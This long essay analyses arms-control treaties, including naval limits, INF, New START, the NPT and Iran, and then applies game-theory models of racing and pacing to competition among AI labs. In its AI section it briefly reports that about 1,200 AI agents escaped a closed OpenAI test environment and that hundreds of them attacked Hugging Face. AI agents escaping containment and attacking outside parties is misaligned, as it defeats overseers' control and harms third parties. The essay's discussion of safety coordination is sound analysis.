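
The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited five powers' battleships without using inspectors. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agreement came about because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report them in time for other countries to react.

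The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stores were, and France might then have doubted Britain's 1925 Locarno promise to defend it against Germany.

Restricting one kind of ship also encouraged the powers to build others. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the powers competed in building them until another treaty in 1930 restricted some of those powers. This resembles leakage, except that the restrained activity moved to other weapons rather than to other countries.

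Any party could leave the treaty after the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice. Its departure would end the treaty for everyone, so no party had to stay bound while another built freely. Japan wanted equality with Britain and the United States, and gave notice in December 1934. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement that let them exceed its limits if an outsider did so, and they used this clause in 1938. Such a clause lets a smaller group keep limiting its arms without committing to fall behind outsiders.

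Two years' notice did not give the other parties enough time to respond. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship more than 80% over the old treaty's weight limit, and hid its true size. Congress approved a 70% expansion of the US Navy in July 1940, but most of the new ships were not ready until 1943 or later. Some of the delay was political, since Congress could have ordered more ships sooner. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, partly because its leaders expected to fall further behind once the new ships arrived.

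### When two parties are enough

In the mid-1980s the United States had roughly 23,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union 40,000, while China had a little over 200. The two superpowers could therefore make deep cuts without worrying much about China. They also shared an interest in preserving their dominance. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their position that might have increased the risk of war between them.

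A country outside a treaty can have a small nuclear arsenal and still build large numbers of the weapons the treaty bans. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. China, which had not signed, later built a large force of such missiles aimed at Taiwan and American bases in the region. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Harry Harris, told Congress that about 95% of China's ground-launched missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

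Russia was also unhappy that the treaty left its neighbours free to build missiles it could not have. In 2007 Russia and the United States invited other countries to accept the same ban, but none with such missiles did. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for other uses, and at shorter range from a mobile launcher, and the two kinds of test together had allowed it to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not settle the dispute.

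The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, five years after accusing Russia of violating it, and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile later that month. President Trump had cited both Russia's violation and China's freedom to build such missiles. It is hard to say which reason mattered more. The United States had stayed in the treaty while China's force grew, and Russia's violation persuaded NATO allies to support the withdrawal. But the United States could have answered Russia with missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the treaty permitted. Leaving also let it place ground-launched missiles in Asia. Because China was outside the treaty, the United States had less reason to stay in once Russia had broken it.

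### After New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile of their choice, which satellites can't do. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

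The limits appear to have mostly held for nearly six years without inspections, though the State Department reported in early 2025 that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times during 2024. Both countries have many warheads in storage and missiles that could carry more than they do, so either could exceed the limits fairly quickly. But the extra warheads wouldn't let it destroy the other's submarines at sea, so the other country would have time to respond.

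The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). After the treaty expired, Russia said it was free to choose its next steps but would observe the old limits if the United States did, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026). By December 2026, neither arsenal was subject to binding limits or inspections, and there were no negotiations to restore them.

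SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, including retired ones. Russia had 5,420 and the United States 5,042. China had about 620, and its arsenal was growing faster than any other. The United States had about a hundred times as many warheads as China in the mid-1980s but has about eight times as many now. SIPRI expects American and Russian deployments to rise as well.

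Washington wants China in any new treaty. The day before New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said "true arms control" was impossible without China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). If the United States wanted as many deployed warheads as Russia and China combined, a limit of 1,550 each for Washington and Moscow would leave it 20 short if China deployed 20, and 600 short if China deployed 600. Some strategists think the United States doesn't need to match its rivals' numbers as long as enough of its weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. On that view, a treaty with Russia alone would still be worthwhile, though a larger Chinese arsenal leaves less room for deep cuts.

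China says its arsenal is on a different scale from those of the United States and Russia, and that the United States should reduce its own first. In October 2026 a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called including China in disarmament talks neither fair nor reasonable, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. Inspections are also riskier for China, because a country with fewer weapons loses more of its protection each time an inspector learns where one is. An equal limit near today's American level would let China build thousands more warheads, while a lower limit for China than for the United States would resemble the one Japan accepted in 1922 and later rejected.

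Missile defence makes a small arsenal still more vulnerable. If 100 Chinese warheads survived an attack, a shield that could stop 100 would leave China unable to retaliate, whereas if 500 Russian warheads survived, 400 would still get through. In a joint statement in May 2026, Russia and China said that Trump's planned missile shield, the Golden Dome, threatened strategic stability (The Standard, *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*, 2026).

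Moscow has a different objection to a three-way treaty, insisting that it also count the arsenals of Britain and France, which are American allies. France is adding warheads, and Britain plans to. India is developing missiles that can reach all of China. Each new party could therefore give another country a reason to demand that its own rival join.

Trump nevertheless proposed to Xi Jinping in May 2026 that all three countries cap their warheads, and said he got a very positive response, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no limits and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), gave no timetable for the dialogue.

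Xi's statement at the summit did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his. He called that "a hard thing", although the cut would still leave the United States with about five times as many warheads as China has today.

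## The non-proliferation treaty and the states outside it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and now has more than 190 members. Four nuclear-armed states are outside it: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The treaty needed 43 ratifications to take effect, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but not those of France and China, which also had nuclear weapons and joined only in 1992.

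### What each side promised

Ireland and other countries began calling for a non-proliferation treaty in the 1950s, but the superpowers didn't start drafting one until the mid-1960s, according to Gibbons (2021). Under the treaty, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others to acquire them. All other members promise never to have any. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for this, and many non-nuclear members complain that the five have not kept their promise.

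Non-nuclear members must also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material from civilian use. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, the amounts it treats as roughly enough for one bomb. It aims to do so within about a month if the material could go into a weapon with little further processing. Inspectors originally concentrated on the sites a state declared, and Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere until the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but members can decline to sign it.

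A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council but doesn't need their consent. A state could therefore build enrichment plants as a member, supposedly for civilian fuel, and then leave and use them to enrich uranium for weapons. Other countries would have three months to respond, or less if the state had already started work on weapons before giving notice.

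### The four outsiders

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so none of them broke it. India refused to sign because the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. In 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Pakistan had begun its own weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India. Both countries tested weapons in May 1998. Israel probably had nuclear weapons by the late 1960s but has never confirmed it.

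*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) discusses research on how the United States dealt with the nuclear programmes of Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. The United States tried to stop the programmes, and when that failed it pressed the three states to conceal their weapons and not to test them. Other goals sometimes came first. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and the defence secretary, Harold Brown, said it still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

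North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not allow inspections under the treaty until 1992. The inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. It gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect, and agreed in 1994 to freeze its reactor in return for fuel and new reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

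Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that people who call North Korea's case a failure of the treaty overlook its success in detecting the violation. But other countries were willing to impose few punishments, because North Korea could shell Seoul and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that only North Korea has ever withdrawn from the treaty and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under its inspections. The second claim is true but narrow, because American intelligence agencies believed that North Korea, already a member, had extracted enough plutonium for one or two weapons before the inspectors arrived.

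### Why there are nine nuclear states and not twenty

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today, although *Durable institution under fire?* counts more than 30 states that have explored building nuclear weapons. South Africa built six weapons, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Kennedy was warning of what could happen if diplomacy failed, so his figures can't show how much the treaty limited the spread.

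One explanation is that most countries don't want nuclear weapons if their neighbours have none. Suppose a weapons programme costs a country 3. If it arms and its neighbour does not, it gains 2 in influence and the neighbour loses 5. If both arm, their weapons cancel out and each loses the 3 it spent. The table shows one country's payoff.

| | Neighbour abstains | Neighbour arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Country abstains** | 0 | −5 |
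| **Country arms** | −1 | −3 |

This is another stag hunt. The country does better to abstain as long as it thinks the chance that its neighbour will arm is below one third. Inspections help by keeping that estimate low. Argentina and Brazil, which had long suspected each other, agreed to mutual inspections in 1991, and both had joined the NPT by 1998.

Alliances protect some countries that do face a nuclear-armed neighbour. If an ally's guarantee reduces the loss from 5 to 2, the country does better to abstain even when it is certain its neighbour will arm. This fits Japan and South Korea, which have relied on American protection since North Korea's test. But the country has to believe the guarantee. France built its own weapons partly because President de Gaulle doubted that the United States would risk its cities to defend Paris. The historian Hal Brands, writing in the same forum as Maddux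 and Macdonald, wonders how much of the effect comes from the promise and how much from the American troops stationed in these countries.

Export controls also make nuclear weapons harder to build. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment and materials. If these controls raise the cost of a programme from 3 to 4, the country in the table arms only if it thinks the chance that its neighbour will arm is above two thirds.

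The controls have not covered every supplier or buyer. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. These countries could thus buy from an outsider that the exporters' group did not control. In 2008, at American urging, the group also exempted India from the rule that customers must open all their nuclear sites to inspection. This gave India one of the main benefits of treaty membership without requiring it to give up its weapons.

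### Punishing entrants together

The great powers can also make weapons less attractive by punishing countries that seek them. In the example, a punishment of 3 would lower the payoff from arming to −6, so the country would abstain even if its neighbour were armed, because abstaining would give it −5.

During the Cold War, neither superpower could easily punish an ally alone, because the ally might turn to the other for help. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union solved this problem by acting together. Both had learned from the early spread of nuclear weapons that an ally that acquired them could disrupt an alliance. By colluding, they could share the burden of enforcement without either exploiting the other's restraint.

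In Coe and Vaynman's theory, collusion between the superpowers works only if most states comply willingly. If 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and 36 were content to abstain, the superpowers would have to coerce only four. Coercing all 40 would be too great a burden. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against records of the treaty's negotiation and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. The evidence supported their predictions, and they concluded that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

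The historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that Coe and Vaynman attribute too much to the superpowers' troubles with France and China. He gives more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the superpowers' ability by then to destroy each other, which gave both a reason to stabilise Europe. On either account, cooperation depended on conditions that may not last. *Durable institution under fire?* warns that enforcement becomes harder when more great powers have to agree, and the Quincy Institute, which favours American military restraint, thinks rivalry among those powers is already weakening enforcement.

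The United States has also imposed sanctions on its own. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that these are more effective than their frequent failures suggest, because the threat of sanctions can deter countries from starting weapons programmes. Suppose 20 countries would like nuclear weapons, and the threat deters 16 of them. The other four have little trade with the United States to lose, so they start programmes anyway and continue after sanctions are imposed. A count of only the sanctioned countries would show four failures and leave out the 16 successes.

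Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. He dates the change to the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law. Miller used data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and studied South Korea and Taiwan, both of which gave up programmes they had begun. Countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. But many of them also had American protection, so it is hard to separate the effect of the fear of sanctions from that of the alliance.

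Sanctions also need a credible promise to lift them, since a country that expects them to continue whatever it does has no reason to stop. Miller (2019) recommended making relief prompt and meaningful when a country agrees to limits. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran, although inspectors had reported that it was keeping to the limits it accepted in 2015.

### Would members have abstained anyway?

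A country that never wanted nuclear weapons loses little by joining the NPT, so a low rate of weapons programmes among members may be weak evidence that the treaty works. Suppose eight of 200 countries want weapons and the treaty changes nobody's mind. If seven of the eight stay out along with 93 others, 7% of outsiders but only 1% of members will seek weapons, and the treaty will look effective even though it changed nothing.

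CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews attempts to address this problem. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to ratify. They estimated the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

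This is better evidence than a simple comparison, and a hidden difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse the result. But a government that wants weapons has good reason to hide it, so the researchers could not match countries by their real intentions. They also had few cases, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended.

Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Taiwan all pursued nuclear weapons after joining the treaty, so the objection that members never intended to build them is too sweeping. None of the four succeeded. Pressure or force from abroad probably mattered more than the promise itself, but the treaty made that pressure easier to organise, because inspectors could report violations and other governments could point to a broken commitment. A new government may also regret its predecessor's promise, but leaving the treaty or expelling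 inspectors would alert the countries most likely to stop it.

### One outsider and its neighbours

A new nuclear power threatens a few rivals a great deal and most countries hardly at all, whereas a country that leaves a climate treaty makes every other country slightly worse off. In the example above, once India had nuclear weapons, Pakistan faced a choice between −5 and −3, so it armed. India's weapons did not change Brazil's choice, which depended on Argentina. One state outside the treaty can therefore lead another to arm without causing the whole treaty to collapse.

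Such reactions can still spread from one rivalry to the next. China's first test in 1964 encouraged India's programme, which in turn encouraged Pakistan's. Some now fear similar chains in the Middle East and East Asia. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. In South Korea, polls regularly find that most people want their country to have nuclear weapons. If it built them, Japan might reconsider its position.

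Past predictions of this kind have mostly been wrong. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, notes that the expected tipping points never came and that far fewer states have sought weapons in recent decades. No neighbour has followed North Korea in the twenty years since its first test, and Egypt did not follow Israel. But Iraq, Libya and Syria had secret programmes, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Israel remains the only nuclear power in the region because of force as well as restraint.

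### The 2026 conference

NPT members hold a review conference about every five years, and its final document needs unanimous approval. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without a final document, the third failure in a row. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) dates the last agreement to 2010 and attributes the 2026 failure to differences over disarmament. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes it to a deadlock over Iran.

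Negotiators had already weakened the text in search of a compromise. The first draft mentioned Iran's "non-compliance", while the last said only that Iran must never develop nuclear weapons, and even that was still disputed. They had also removed an expression of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Six months later, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

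The treaty stays in force even when its members fail to agree on a final document, because they extended it indefinitely in 1995. But repeated failure may make non-nuclear members less willing to accept new inspections or help enforce existing ones.

### Iran

Iran is still a member of the NPT, but inspectors have not seen its main nuclear sites since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed them. The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The IAEA doesn't know what has happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that this would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and the agency counts 25 kg per bomb, which also gives about ten.

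In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in twenty years. Russia and China voted against the referral, according to the Bulgarian website Pogled.info (2026). If that is right, the great powers no longer agree on how to treat Iran, the hardest case. That month inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant but no other facility. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

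On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not return to the bombed sites until the war was definitely over and Iran's conditions had been met. He suggested that the IAEA probably wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked. Iraq had similar reasons for obstructing inspectors in the 1990s. Secrecy would serve Iran equally well if it were building a bomb, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is true. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

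Pressure to leave the treaty has grown inside Iran. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Parliament has had a withdrawal bill since March. A hardline faction argues that the wars proved Iran needs a nuclear deterrent, according to Khatiri's *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026), written for a hawkish American think tank. A member of the parliamentary security committee warned that leaving would look like a move towards weapons and help other countries act against Iran. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 1 November that Iran remained a member and was keeping its commitments.

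If Iran left the treaty, inspections would change little because they have already nearly stopped. But leaving would remove a legal barrier to building nuclear weapons, and Iran's neighbours would probably think it more likely to build them. Other governments may also notice that Israel and the United States bombed a member with no nuclear weapons, while nobody has attacked North Korea since it left and acquired them.

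### A ban without nuclear-armed members

Many non-nuclear states, frustrated with the slow pace of disarmament, negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons completely. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. Unlike the test-ban treaty, it didn't need particular states to ratify it before it could take effect. Any 50 were enough, and it took effect in January 2021. More than 70 states have joined.

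None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and neither has any NATO member. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen since 2017, but mainly because Russia and the United States have been dismantling retired warheads, which they were already doing before the treaty existed.

The prohibition treaty is legally secure partly because it adds few new obligations for its members. Nearly all had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, though they now also promise not to host another country's weapons or help anyone use them. Supporters hope the ban will gradually make the weapons less acceptable, even in countries that reject it. Ten more non-nuclear members might further that aim, but they would have no warheads to give up.

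## Restraint among competing AI labs

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable AI systems. The lab with the best model wins customers, investors and researchers. It may also find it easier to stay ahead, because AI systems now help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Spending commitments add to the pressure to compete. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

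A lab that goes too fast may build a system it can't control. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The damage was small, but a more capable group of agents might cause a catastrophe that harmed every lab. Each lab therefore has a selfish reason to be careful and to want the same of its rivals. But it also has a reason to go faster, because it keeps the profits from doing so and shares the risk with others.

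*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) began the formal study of this problem. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses once how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winning AI is safe equals the winner's level of precaution.

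Suppose two AI teams are racing, and each chooses a level of precautions from 0 to 1. That level is the team's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, but it is also subtracted from the team's capability. One team is 0.3 ahead in capability, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The team behind would give up all its precautions to win, so the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its own at 0.3 or less, which leaves at least a 70% chance of disaster. If each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could raise its precautions to 0.6. The other team could then win only by cutting its precautions below 0.3, and it would value a 30% chance of its own safe victory no more than a 60% chance of its rival's. Armstrong and his colleagues found that more teams, more hostility and, more surprisingly, better information about one another's capabilities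 can each increase the danger.

### Racing or pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they advance at any time and respond to each other. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold, but once the more advanced firm passes it, a catastrophe could permanently end both firms' profits. Firms "pace" when they advance only as fast as the threshold.

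Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 40% and lowers its rival's by about 20%, and the threshold advances at half of full speed. Profits then grow by about 20% a year if both firms race and 10% if both pace. The table gives the value of each path in years of current profit, with future profits discounted at 30% a year. For simplicity, the risk is the same however far the firms go past the threshold.

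| Yearly risk of catastrophe past the threshold | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 15% | 4 | 5 | Either racing or pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5 | Only pacing |

Pacing is an equilibrium only if neither firm would gain by racing instead. At a 5% risk, the extra growth from racing is worth more than the safety it sacrifices, so firms cannot sustain pacing. At 15% the firms are in a stag hunt, in which both would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does better to race too. A leader that slowed down alone would give up about 20% of growth a year to avoid a 15% risk, and would lose its lead. At 25% the risk is greater than the growth given up, so the leader would gain by pacing for a while even if its rival never slowed down.

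The boundaries between these three regions are at 10% and 20%. If the safety threshold advanced at three quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 5% and 10%, because firms would give up less growth by waiting for it. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain. Greater patience also helps if the risk grows with distance past the threshold.

The table assumes that both firms start at the threshold. If they are already far beyond it, their existing systems remain dangerous even during a pause, and safety may take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing. In this model, the danger depends only on the leader's capability, so a pause by the firm behind does not make anyone safer.

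The firms in the model also know where the threshold is and how large the risk is. Real labs know neither, and in the threshold experiments described earlier, uncertainty about the threshold was enough to make cooperation collapse. Labs may also disagree about the risk. A lab that put the risk at 5% a year would want to race even if its rival put it at 25%.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Labs often have more capable models than the public knows about. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of the company. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay before a firm deploys what it has developed, and rivals see only what it has deployed. A firm can therefore speed up in secret, and by the time its rival notices and starts racing, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close.

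With a 15% yearly risk, pacing in the example above can survive a delay of up to about three years. With an 11% risk, it can survive a delay of only about six months, because pacing is then barely better than racing and even a small secret lead is worth having. With a risk of 20% or more, it can survive any delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. They are independent experts who work inside a lab with much the same access as its employees. Evaluators can deter a secret acceleration only if rivals learn of their findings, but a lab may fear that the evaluators will reveal its trade secrets. Arms inspections pose the same problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that labs which promised employee-like access have not fully granted it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

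This case for openness seems to conflict with Armstrong and his colleagues' finding that information can increase the danger. In their model, a team that learns its rival is close behind cuts its precautions, and the race ends before anyone can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, which discourages both from speeding up first. Openness is therefore more likely to help if labs have time to respond before a lead becomes decisive, and recursive self-improvement could shorten that time.

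### Three labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing labs with labs that all follow the same limit. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Devoting a smaller share delays the end of the period and gives safety research more time.

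If one of three equal labs speeds up and adds three percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three, each lab bears the same expected loss, but the one that sped up counts only its own, a third of the total. Labs also compete for commercial leadership, and finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning it. In Gan's main scenario, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning instead of one in three. This gain comes entirely at its rivals' expense, so if all three speed up equally, nobody's odds improve.

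Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. If one rule covered all three labs, they would do best to delay another month whenever that reduced the hazard by at least 0.0025. A lab deciding alone, with no prize to win, would require a reduction of at least 0.0075 because it counts only a third of the harm. With the prize, it would require about 0.083.

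| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no advantage in finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |

The common rule reduces the risk so much because it almost stops capability research. Progress continues only because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a large amount. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the period by only a year, the chance of catastrophe is still almost one in two.

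Gan also calculates what happens when one lab limits itself and the other two choose what is best for them.

| One lab limits research to | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had the same limit | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals here slow down a little rather than speeding up to take advantage of the lab's restraint, because each now has only one serious competitor and gains less from extra speed. But by Gan's formulas, at 0.06% the restrained lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in eighty.

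These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based its figures on judgment. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the importance of finishing early to produce that share, so the first row of the comparison is an assumption rather than a result. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If the risk is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no prize makes the labs race as fast as he assumed. In surveys he cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were 5% to 10%, though the surveys did not assume a full-speed takeoff. The paper is one economist's work and has not been peer reviewed.

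Labs in Gan's model also set their research share once for the whole period, so they can't threaten to speed up if a rival does. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make that threat, and some of them pace themselves without any rule. The two models therefore differ on whether labs could restrain themselves voluntarily.

In Gan's model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign competitors could read whatever they published. The model also leaves out the risk of criminals using the findings.

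### What the labs did in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The exception makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a pause by a firm that is behind achieves nothing. But if every lab followed the same policy and none had a significant lead, no lab would pause.

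In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the automation of AI research. The signatories, who included senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the letter helped to establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate, which is useful in a stag hunt.

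After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model a few days later. In late September it paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved an October release after internal safety tests. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

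In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed slowing the whole industry. Labs would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if labs used it to make their systems safer. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators.

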